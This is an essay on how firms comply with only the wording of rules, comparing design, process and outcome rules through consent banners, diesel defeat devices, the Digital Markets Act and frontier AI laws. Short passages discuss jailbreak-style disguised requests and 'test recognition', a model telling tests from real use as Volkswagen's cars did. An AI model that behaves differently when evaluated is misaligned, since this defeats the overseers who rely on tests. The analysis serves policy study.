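# Outcome-based and design-based rules against letter-only compliance by AI firms

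## What letter-only compliance is and how rules try to prevent it

European privacy law requires a website to get a visitor's consent before it stores advertising cookies, the small files that let companies follow a browser from one site to the next. A site might meet this duty with a banner that has one large, bright "accept" button. A visitor who wants to refuse has to open a settings screen, find a second screen behind it, and switch the advertisers off there. The site has asked for consent and made refusal possible, but a visitor in a hurry will probably press the bright button, so the recorded consent is poor evidence of what the visitor wanted.

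Such conduct is *letter-only compliance*. It fits, or arguably fits, the wording of a rule but does not serve the rule's purpose. Tax, accounting and environmental lawyers have long dealt with it. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have put special duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Letter-only compliance has therefore become a practical matter for AI, since a company can save time and money by reading its duties narrowly. A legislator who expects narrow readings can specify exactly what the firm must build or do, or can leave that to the firm and test whether the intended result came about. It is not obvious which approach better prevents letter-only compliance, and the answer may differ from one duty to the next.

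The definition includes the word "arguably" because the two-screen banner may well be unlawful. Most European data protection authorities now think a site must not make users go through extra screens to refuse, and a court that read the consent rule by its purpose could have reached that conclusion from the start. But until someone rules on the banner, the firm can argue that it complies and keep using it.

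### Breach, error and disagreement

A site that stores the cookies before the visitor has clicked anything openly breaches the consent rule under any reading, and an inspector with a browser can prove it in a minute. A site can also violate the rule through an honest error, such as a programmer connecting the "refuse" button to the wrong script, and the firm will normally fix the button once somebody reports it. The owner of the two-screen banner has no such error to fix, because the banner works as designed.

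The definition excludes motive because regulators can rarely see it, and because a sincere firm can produce the same result as a cynical one if the rule is bad enough. For example, a compliance officer who copies a standard banner from a supplier may never have thought about whether visitors can refuse.

Letter-only compliance is hardest to distinguish from honest disagreement over an unclear rule. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public registry of code packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the following month's breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute thinks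 legal uncertainty may explain part of this, and it recommends interpreting the definition according to its purpose. An outsider cannot tell from a company's silence alone whether it is exploiting the wording or honestly believes the duty does not apply.

One rough test for letter-only compliance is to ask the firm to defend its conduct by the rule's purpose, not just its wording. Two lawyers who disagree about what counts as a serious incident can each defend their reading by what a regulator needs to know, but the owner of the two-screen banner would struggle to explain how the second screen helps anyone choose.

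### Design, process and outcome rules

A *design rule* specifies a feature, technology or document that the firm must have. An *outcome rule* specifies a result and tests whether the firm achieved it. A *process rule*, which scholars call management-based regulation, falls between the two and makes the firm write and follow its own risk plan. A legislator could use any of these forms to require AI firms to stop people from getting a chatbot's help with biological weapons.

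| Kind of rule | The duty | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Run a filter that blocks requests on a listed set of subjects | Whether the filter exists and covers the list |
| Process | Write, publish and follow a plan for preventing misuse | Whether the plan exists and staff followed it |
| Outcome | Keep the share of dangerous requests that get a useful answer below x | The share, measured in a test |

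The legislator wants nobody to build a weapon with the model's help. Each entry in the right-hand column is a *proxy*, a measurable thing that a rule checks in place of its actual goal. A *false pass* occurs when the check records compliance but the rule's purpose was not served, as when an inspector ticks "refusal available" for the two-screen banner.

Outcome rules avoid this problem only as far as the test resembles real use. Suppose, for illustration, that x is 1% and a tester sends the model 1,000 dangerous requests in plain English. The model gives a useful answer to four of them, or 0.4%, so the developer passes. But suppose real attackers disguise their requests as fiction or split them into harmless-looking steps, and one attempt in five succeeds. The rate in real use is then 20%, fifty times the measured rate. This can happen without any cheating by the developer if the tester's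 requests differ from those attackers use. Comparing design rules with outcome rules therefore largely means comparing how far each rule's proxy is from its purpose, and how easily a firm can improve its score on the proxy without serving the purpose any better.

Rules also differ in how precise they are, a difference that writers on AI regulation often discuss under similar names. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol or to train them with a particular technique. Specific rules give firms more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. This distinction is separate from the one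 in the table, since a rule about outcomes can be as vague as "safe and secure", which includes no test, or as precise as "below 1% on this set of requests".

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues advise lawmakers to start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and add specific rules as knowledge grows. Two of their stated assumptions are that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If the first is true, developers would exploit loosely worded principles. The proposal therefore depends mostly on close oversight, and it would be much weaker if a legislature adopted the principles but left the regulator short of staff.

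### How existing regimes mix the kinds

Regulatory regimes rarely use only one kind of rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes. This is a principle, and it doesn't specify how consent banners should be designed. Data protection authorities later added design guidance, including where a refusal option should appear, after researchers had found that many banners made refusing harder than accepting.

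Emissions law, by contrast, starts with the outcome. The EU caps the nitrogen oxides that a car may emit per kilometre (180 milligrams for a diesel car under the Euro 5 standard) and lets the manufacturer choose the technology. But a car's emissions depend on speed, temperature and load, so the legislator also had to prescribe a test, which for many years was a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory. Because a manufacturer can prepare for a fixed cycle, the law also bans *defeat devices*, parts or programs that weaken a car's emission controls outside test conditions, such as Volkswagen's diesel software. The outcome rule thus came with a prescribed test and a ban on certain designs, both meant to keep the measurements reliable.

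The Digital Markets Act applies to large platform companies that the European Commission has designated as *gatekeepers*, the first of which have had to comply since March 2024. Most of the Act lists conduct that it requires or forbids. For example, gatekeepers must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Act also imposes an *effectiveness duty*, which legally requires gatekeepers to show that their measures achieve the aim of each obligation. A gatekeeper that permits what the list requires, but on terms that hardly anybody would accept, may breach this duty even if it appears to satisfy every item on the list. This is why Apple's terms for app developers have drawn much attention.

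### The frontier AI laws

Lawmakers working on frontier AI have relied much more on process rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus around requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and the state laws discussed below. Such a framework, or *frontier AI framework*, is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models.

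The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 contains mainly design rules, because it specifies documents. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure.

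The words "mitigate" and "adequately" refer to results, but the Act sets no threshold for either. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, fills this gap with a process. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a safety framework, applies it and reports on each model. The rules for the most capable models are therefore mainly about process. The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that since that date the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

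California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing their approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and risks from the company's own internal use. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single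 incident of weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or escape from control.

The core of SB 53 is a process rule, but the law also includes some design rules, such as a requirement to publish a transparency report for each new model. Some of the required contents are easy to provide: the developer's web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore comply with the wording without reporting a theft that has not yet killed or injured anyone, even though the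 Legislature's stated reason for the reports was to let government monitor emerging risks.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This provision differs from the rest because the test is whether a statement misleads, so a developer cannot comply by filling in headings.

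SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency to achieve safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 omits: annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and penalties of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeat violations. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

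**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its text matches California's law, so it too is mainly a process rule. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A single bland paragraph per heading might arguably satisfy California's law and would be harder to defend under New York's. New York also creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

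Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Because of the "or", a company that is slow to reach a determination might argue that the 72 hours start at the later point. The Illinois bill keeps only the reasonable-belief trigger.

**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to have a framework from 1 January 2028. From the same date, it also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which is the new element of the law. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, the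 auditor sees unredacted documents, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit duty, but negotiators later removed it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the developer met the statute's requirements and followed its own framework, so a developer that faithfully follows an unambitious framework can get a clean report. The audit therefore does not turn the law into an outcome rule. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law because the state requires disclosure and leaves buyers and others to judge the product. None of these laws, including the EU's, sets a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be or how often its safeguards may fail.

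Whether that is a defect depends on what one thinks the purpose is. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against design rules but a weaker one against outcome rules, which don't specify a technology and don't become outdated in the same way, provided somebody keeps the test up to date.

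*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. In its account, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the claims. California's Legislature likewise declared an intent "to create more transparency" and added that safety would depend in part on developers' taking due care. Judged by that aim, a company complies with only the letter of SB 53 if it publishes every required document but outsiders learn little from them. It is doubtful how much California can verify. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats independent verification as what Illinois added to a group of laws, including California's, that had relied on developers' own documents. The statutory text supports Cooley's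 view over the report's, since the California office receives summaries and incident reports but no auditor's findings.

### Where evidence can come from

The frontier AI laws are too new to show which kind of rule works. California's has been in force for eleven months, and New York's and Illinois's do not yet apply. Much of the evidence has to come from older regulatory regimes, and what it can establish varies.

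Theory can identify where a firm gains by satisfying the proxy alone, but not how often firms do so. Experiments can test causes, because a researcher can move the "refuse" button, or change who pays an auditor, while holding everything else fixed. Surveys of consent banners measure frequency by counting what thousands of sites do under a principle with design guidance attached. Car testing provides rarer evidence, because engineers can measure the same vehicle in the laboratory and on the road and calculate the size of a false pass. It also has the longest record of an outcome rule under pressure from the firms it binds. The Digital Markets Act supplies few cases, and the Commission chose them, but they show an effectiveness duty being applied to companies that can afford to contest every word.

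Audits of AI developers' disclosures cover the relevant firms, but they mostly show how process and design rules fare, because those are the rules that exist. The closest evidence on outcome rules is technical evidence about whether anyone can measure a model's dangerous abilities, or the strength of its safeguards, well enough to base a legal duty on the result. This depends heavily on *test recognition*, a tested object's ability to tell test conditions from ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers had to program that ability into their cars, but a language model may acquire it in training without anyone intending it.

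## Theory: how each kind of rule can be met on paper

A firm that wants to comply only on paper looks for something the rule does not check. Design, process and outcome rules each leave different things unchecked, so each typically fails in its own way. The theory comes mostly from scholars of tax, company accounts, food safety and diesel engines. Few of them had AI in mind, but their analysis of what a firm gains from reading a rule narrowly also applies to AI firms.

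### Design rules and creative compliance

The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet calls letter-only compliance *creative compliance*. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) distinguishes it from other responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, some pay and complain, and some hide the cash. People who can afford lawyers may instead rearrange the transaction so that the words of the tax law no longer cover it. If the tax office objects, they say that they applied the law. Even if they lose in court, they usually escape the penalties and disgrace of fraud.

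Letter-only compliance relies on gaps in the law, exemptions, and definitions precise enough to work around. When Britain planned to extend value added tax to domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a business expense, and sold the institutions hot water, which carried no tax. City of London employers avoided national insurance contributions by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, they paid bonuses in fine wine instead.

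McBarnet's most instructive case, from joint research with the legal scholar Christopher Whelan, is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. Company B counted as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. To avoid this, A and its bank would each take half the shares and appoint half the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. With three directors each, A had six of the nine votes. A therefore controlled every decision, but B met neither part of the definition, so A could keep B's borrowing out of its accounts.

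These rules define a category rather than prescribe equipment, but design rules have the same weakness because they also list features that an inspector can see. A firm can supply the listed features and change something else. There is already an example in AI hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing performance but had a slower data link. A year later the US government rewrote the limits to cover both chips.

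A developer could treat a required misuse filter in the same way. Suppose the law lists forty subjects that the filter must cover. The developer covers all forty but makes the filter so insensitive that it stops only the crudest requests, because a stricter one would annoy paying customers. An inspector who checks only that the filter covers the list will record a false pass. The legislator can add a rule about sensitivity, but the developer can then look for another setting the rules don't cover.

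McBarnet and Whelan use "formalism" to mean relying on clear, detailed rules and reading them literally. In *Constructing Compliance*, Picciotto (2005) largely accepts their finding that formalism moves avoidance elsewhere without ending it, but objects that the idea of creative compliance assumes everybody knows what the rule requires. Picciotto asked colleagues which expenses an employee may deduct from taxable income and got significantly different answers, even from tax researchers. The exercise was informal, but it suggests that some of what a regulator takes for gaming will be sincere misreading, in which case the rule needs repair anyway.

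### Process rules and plans that commit to little

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Process rules intervene when the firm plans, design rules when it acts, and outcome rules when its activity produces results for society. (Their terms for design and outcome rules are technology-based and performance-based regulation.)

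Coglianese and Lazer's main example is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally inspected carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at each stage of production, identify the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. The processor chooses the limits and the methods. They conclude that this approach can work well when firms differ a lot from one another and regulators struggle to measure the results. The firm knows its own plant better than any official, and its staff may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them.

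Measurement is difficult in frontier AI, since nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. Lawmakers therefore have a respectable theoretical reason for choosing process rules. But Coglianese and Lazer also warn that the meaning of "good management" is ambiguous, and a firm can exploit this ambiguity.

Two hypothetical developers each have a safety plan that covers the required heading. Developer A promises to withhold any model that gives useful answers to more than 1% of a published set of dangerous requests. Developer B promises to take appropriate measures whenever it judges a risk to be unacceptable. If A releases a model that scores 1.2%, it has broken its plan and may owe a fine. B could release the same model without breaking its plan. A duty to follow one's own plan therefore penalises firms for making specific promises, unless the law also sets how specific the plan must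 be or somebody with authority can reject a weak one. New York partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related pattern, *symbolic compliance*, in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but didn't make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired and promoted. In later work, Edelman argued that judges came to accept such offices and policies as evidence of compliance, so the employers' own idea of compliance became part of the law.

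Symbolic compliance can happen without anyone planning to evade the rule. The people in a safety office may be sincere but have no power to delay a product. Edelman also acknowledged that compliance structures can have real effects, because an equal-opportunity office employs people who may push for its official aims. Members of a safety team could do the same, even if the developer set up the team mainly to satisfy a statute. This is the best argument that even a weak process rule does some good, though the effect depends on whether the team can stop anything.

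The American food rule guards against empty plans by backing its process rule with an outcome rule. Inspectors may take their own samples, and a processor that ships contaminated meat violates the rule whatever its plan says. The state frontier AI laws have no such check on results. Even with better safeguards, process rules may do only limited good. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, found that such strategies can help but judged the results unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

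How to classify a law that mainly requires disclosure, such as California's, depends on its aim. According to Coglianese and Lazer, a disclosure rule meant to make managers think harder about risk is an elementary process rule. If the aim is to inform the public, an informed public is the outcome the law seeks, and the regulator can either prescribe the form of the disclosure or require that it actually inform people. A legislator could in principle write an outcome rule for transparency, under which a developer fails if competent outsiders cannot work out from its documents what it tested and found.

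### Outcome rules and the law of the test

The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations all favoured outcome rules, on the ground that firms can find cheaper ways to reach a goal than officials can prescribe. Coglianese and Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017) gives the main theoretical reason for caution. An outcome rule nominally requires a result, but the regulator can enforce only the result it measures, so in practice the firm has to pass a test. The freedom to choose the means, which is the rule's attraction, also lets the firm choose a means that works only in the test. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that such rules can be no more effective than the tests regulators devise. They had in mind diesel engines that ran cleanly in the laboratory and switched to a dirtier mode on the road.

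A firm can also pass a test without cheating and still harm the public. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, an essay by Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of the first American airbags. The safety test used crash dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers designed airbags to inflate at a speed suited to that size. The airbags protected many people, but they also killed children and small adults in minor accidents. The manufacturers did not need to detect the test or hide anything to pass. Regulators fixed the problem by adding dummies of other sizes, but a car that detects when it is being tested would probably pass whichever dummies were used.

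In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why people shift effort towards whatever is measured. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer pays more for the measured task, the worker puts more effort into it. When the tasks compete for the same time and attention, the worker neglects the unmeasured task because each hour spent on it now means more lost pay. The best contract may therefore have a small bonus or none, even if the employer can measure part of the job quite accurately. The employer can also give the hard-to-measure task to someone else.

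Suppose a developer has 100 hours of safety work to allocate and regulators test only dangerous requests in English. A heavy fine for failing may move hours from other languages to English, and the model could become more dangerous overall while its score improves. This conclusion depends on the tasks competing. If the techniques that stop dangerous answers in English also stop them in Hindi, work on the test helps with both and a strong incentive does no damage. Anyone assessing a proposed AI test would want to know which case applies, which the theory cannot determine.

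The multitask model also applies to design and process rules, since a firm that spends its safety budget on required documents has less left for other safety work. But a firm usually faces more pressure to improve a numerical score than a document, particularly if it needs a passing score to be allowed to sell the product.

### When faking pays

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much an outcome rule depends on detection. A developer can spend 10 to really comply, or 2 to pass the test while its product behaves as before in ordinary use. The fine for faking is 40, and *p* is the chance that the regulator discovers it. Faking then costs 2 + 40*p* on average, which is less than 10 as long as *p* is below 20%.

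The threshold is the saving from faking divided by the fine, here 8 divided by 40. Doubling the fine halves the detection rate the regulator needs. A fine smaller than the saving cannot deter anyone by itself, even if detection is certain. California's cap of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. If the Commission imposed the full amount, a fake that saved €30 million would be profitable only if the chance of detection was below 10%.

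Suppose each firm would do 100 units of harm without regulation. A design rule that every firm obeys leaves 70, because the required technology is only moderately useful. An outcome rule leaves 10 at a firm that complies and 100 at a firm that fakes compliance. If a share *f* of firms fake, the average harm under the outcome rule is 10(1 − *f*) + 100*f*, or 10 + 90*f*. The outcome rule therefore leaves less harm than the design rule as long as fewer than two thirds of firms fake.

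So far all firms have the same costs, so either every firm fakes or none does. To show how detection affects the share of fakers, suppose instead that the cost of real compliance is spread evenly across firms from 2 to 18, which keeps the average at 10. A firm then fakes if its own cost is above 2 + 40*p*.

| Chance of detection | Firms that fake | Average harm, outcome rule | Average harm, design rule |
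|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5% | 89 | 70 |
| 10% | 75% | 78 | 70 |
| 13.3% | 66.7% | 70 | 70 |
| 20% | 50% | 55 | 70 |
| 30% | 25% | 33 | 70 |

On these numbers, the outcome rule is better once the regulator catches a little over 13% of fakers. This low threshold suggests that an outcome rule can be worth having even if many firms cheat. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the design rule reduces harm so little. If the required technology left 30 units of harm instead of 70, the outcome rule would be better only if fewer than 22% of firms faked.

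The model is also biased against outcome rules because it assumes that nobody gets around the design rule. If half the firms satisfied only the wording of the design rule and went on doing 100 units of harm, average harm under that rule would rise to 85, and the outcome rule would be better until five sixths of firms faked compliance with it. Design rules also become less effective over time. A filter that removes 30 units of harm this year may remove 10 next year, after attackers have learned to avoid it.

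A more serious omission is that a person who wants help with a weapon can try every AI model and use one that provides it. Averaging makes sense for car exhaust, because each car pollutes separately, but it makes less sense for AI misuse, where the harm depends on the worst developer. If one of five developers under an outcome rule fakes compliance, average harm is 28, far below the design rule's 70. But harm from the worst developer is 100, which makes the outcome rule worse than the design rule by that measure. For misuse, the tolerable share of fakers may therefore be close to zero.

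The model leaves out the cost of building a good test, which may be large. It also leaves out lawsuits, whistleblowers and loss of reputation, all of which make faking less attractive. It treats the fine and the saving as one-time amounts, but Volkswagen's cheating went undiscovered for nearly seven years, and the company could profit from it in each of them. The model also covers only deliberate failures. If the test misses an important kind of harm, as the airbag test did, even honest firms will leave more than 10 units of harm, and a higher fine will not help.

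### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues argue for starting with principles. For each requirement, they ask how well people understand the risk and whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it. They think that most frontier AI risks are poorly understood and that little is known about how to reduce them. A legislator who prescribed a specific safety technique today might choose one that does not work, and would give developers little reason to invent a better one. Schuett and colleagues add that a few very rich companies can cope with some legal uncertainty.

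Schuett and colleagues recommend different approaches for different duties. They say lawmakers can already list the categories of information that developers should report. For preventing misuse, they advise standard-setters to set objectives rather than name techniques. An objective such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) would be an outcome rule.

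Schuett and colleagues' label "principle-based" covers outcome and process rules as well as broad duties, which can confuse the comparison with specific rules. They cite the Volkswagen scandal as an example of firms gaming specific rules, while Coglianese treats it as a failure of outcome regulation. Both descriptions are correct, because an emissions limit is a specific rule about an outcome. The scandal therefore shows that firms can game a precise outcome rule when its test is predictable, but it doesn't settle whether to prefer principles.

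One objection to vague principles is that they are hard to enforce, and Schuett and colleagues concede that regulators find compliance with them harder to verify. They are also unsure whether developers' poor incentives favour rules or principles, since a company that exploits loopholes in rules may also interpret a principle in its own favour. They suggest that close oversight might require developers to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and might even involve regulators working permanently in developers' offices.

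British accounting suggests what happens without such supervision. From 1991 the Financial Reporting Review Panel could override literal compliance with accounting rules if the accounts did not give "a true and fair view", and it announced that it would. According to McBarnet, ten years later it had never used this power against creative compliance. A separate standard required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just the legal form, but the panel had invoked it only once, against a small company. Avoidance had apparently continued, since McBarnet and Whelan found plenty of accounts that other observers thought were close to breaking the rules.

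The panel had reason to be careful, because a court defeat would have encouraged imitators and even a victory can give companies a new argument for avoiding the rules. In 1981 the authorities successfully prosecuted directors of the company Argyll for including a business in the group accounts before fully acquiring it, although the directors said they effectively controlled it. Companies later cited the case to argue that the law required them to leave orphan subsidiaries out of their accounts. An AI regulator with a broad safety principle and a small legal department would face similar risks, against opponents with much more money.

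McBarnet also gives a reason to worry about the second half of Schuett and colleagues' proposal, in which specific rules gradually supplement the principles. They see this as the regime maturing, but in McBarnet's account principles repeatedly lose their force this way. The accounting standard on substance took nine years and four drafts, and companies' demands for guidance produced detailed examples that some readers then treated as new rules to work around. Firms do need guidance, so some of this is unavoidable. The proposal is more defensible if the principle stays legally binding alongside the rules, so that satisfying an example does not by itself prove compliance with the principle. Picciotto reports that the regulation scholar John Braithwaite similarly suggests combining general principles with specific rules.

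### Anti-avoidance clauses and their cost

There is a more general argument against relying on rules of any kind. The legislator has to publish a rule before firms respond to it. However carefully the legislator drafts it, a firm can then look for conduct the text does not cover, and it needs to find only one example. Adding text closes old loopholes but may open new ones. On this view, firms can always game advance guidance, and the choice between design and outcome rules affects only how they do it.

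Lawyers reasonably reply that a court can read a rule by its purpose as well as its text. A legislature can also add an *anti-avoidance clause*, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement meant to escape the rule. The Digital Markets Act has such an article. British judges developed a version for tax in *Ramsay* (1982), where a taxpayer had created an artificial loss through a circle of loans, share issues and sales that cancelled each other out. The judges looked at the transactions as a whole and found no business purpose. An adviser who expects such a reading cannot sell a scheme just by pointing to the words of the statute, which makes the firm's advantage in moving second much smaller.

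The reply doesn't remove the problem completely. The judges in *Ramsay* had remarked that the transactions were "all over by lunch" and served no business purpose. Tax planners studied these remarks, and later schemes lasted longer and came with a documented business purpose. Companies also tried to get around Parliament's new definition of a subsidiary. The new test was, broadly, whether one company actually exercised a dominant influence over another, and legislators deliberately refused to explain it further. Companies set up 50–50 joint ventures and argued that, as neither partner was dominant, neither had to put the venture in its accounts. Still, these schemes are harder to defend than the orphan subsidiary, and a real joint venture requires a partner who could say no.

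The main drawback is a loss of legal certainty. When British courts and regulators began to judge substance over form, lawyers and accountants complained that the new approach was vague and retroactive and gave officials too much power. McBarnet takes these complaints seriously but notes that firms had provoked the change by abusing specific rules. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a similar dilemma. Constantly revising narrow rules is expensive and may still not keep up with evasion, while broad standards inevitably catch conduct that they should not. An honest AI developer could find out after releasing a model that a regulator interprets the developer's duties more broadly than anyone had suggested. The developer might then delay useful products or write less in its public documents.

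This burden is probably smaller for frontier AI than for income tax. Millions of ordinary people have to work out their own tax, most without a lawyer, whereas the special duties for frontier models fall on a few companies that can ask the regulator for its view. Answering them carries some risk, because each answer could help somebody design the next scheme. British tax officials told McBarnet that accountants often sought informal views on "hypothetical" transactions. The officials would have preferred not to give rulings this way, but they valued the requests because they learned from them what the planners were thinking of trying next.

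## Experiments on consent design and on auditors

Most experiments on design test consent banners, which are easy to vary and have a clear effect on what users click. The best experiment on checking compliance studied pollution auditors in India.

### Moving the refusal button

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States and had them install a browser extension. As participants browsed as usual, the extension showed a consent notice in one of eight designs on every fourth page they visited. Each participant saw every design several times, so the researchers could compare each person's responses across designs and learn more from a small sample.

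Some notices had "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the first page. Others, like the two-screen banner, had only "accept all" there. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding controls to that page for choosing by purpose or by company lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Both results probably occurred because 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page. If a rule requires only that refusal be "available", a site can comply by putting it on a page that hardly anybody opens.

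The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues regard them as a best case because they should cope with consent notices better than most people. But they were also Americans with little experience of European banners, which limits what a European regulator can infer from the results.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted evidence about people in France. For *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (2024), Bielova, Litvine and colleagues tested six cookie banners on 3,947 people there, using quotas for age, sex and education. Participants looked up product details on three invented shopping sites that they believed were real. Each participant saw one of the six banners on both of the first two sites. On the third, everyone saw a neutral banner with identical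 buttons for accepting and refusing.

| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or customised, first site | Refused or customised, neutral banner on third site |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 19% |
| Refusal only on a second page | 4% | 10% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | little changed |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Buttons mention being tracked | 47% | 36% |
| Traffic-light colours and warning icons | 38% | 27% |

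Hiding the refusal option cut refusals by about three quarters. People who had twice seen a banner without a visible refusal button also refused less often when a third site offered one. A banner that hides the refusal option may therefore reduce refusals on other sites, and a rule that examines one site at a time will miss this effect. The experiment measured the effect only minutes later, so it may fade.

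Highlighting the "accept" button made no detectable difference. Bielova and colleagues suggest that people already accept out of habit, and half of those who accepted gave habit as a reason. A design rule against brightly coloured "accept" buttons would therefore have had no detectable effect in this experiment.

In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2020) showed 150 students in Austria and Germany a mock flight-search site whose consent dialog listed three purposes, all unticked. One version, copied from a real airline, added a yellow button marked "Select all and confirm". With this button, 54% of participants agreed to all three purposes, compared with 23% without it. The comparison version had no "select all" button, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the shortcut.

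The yellow button also overrode whatever the user had ticked. In the two groups that saw the button, 55 people clicked it, and 19 of them had first ticked at least one box, apparently expecting their selection to count. People who saw the airline's version remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more once they learned what they had agreed to. These results are better evidence of a defective choice than a high acceptance rate would be, because a high rate could mean that people don't mind cookies.

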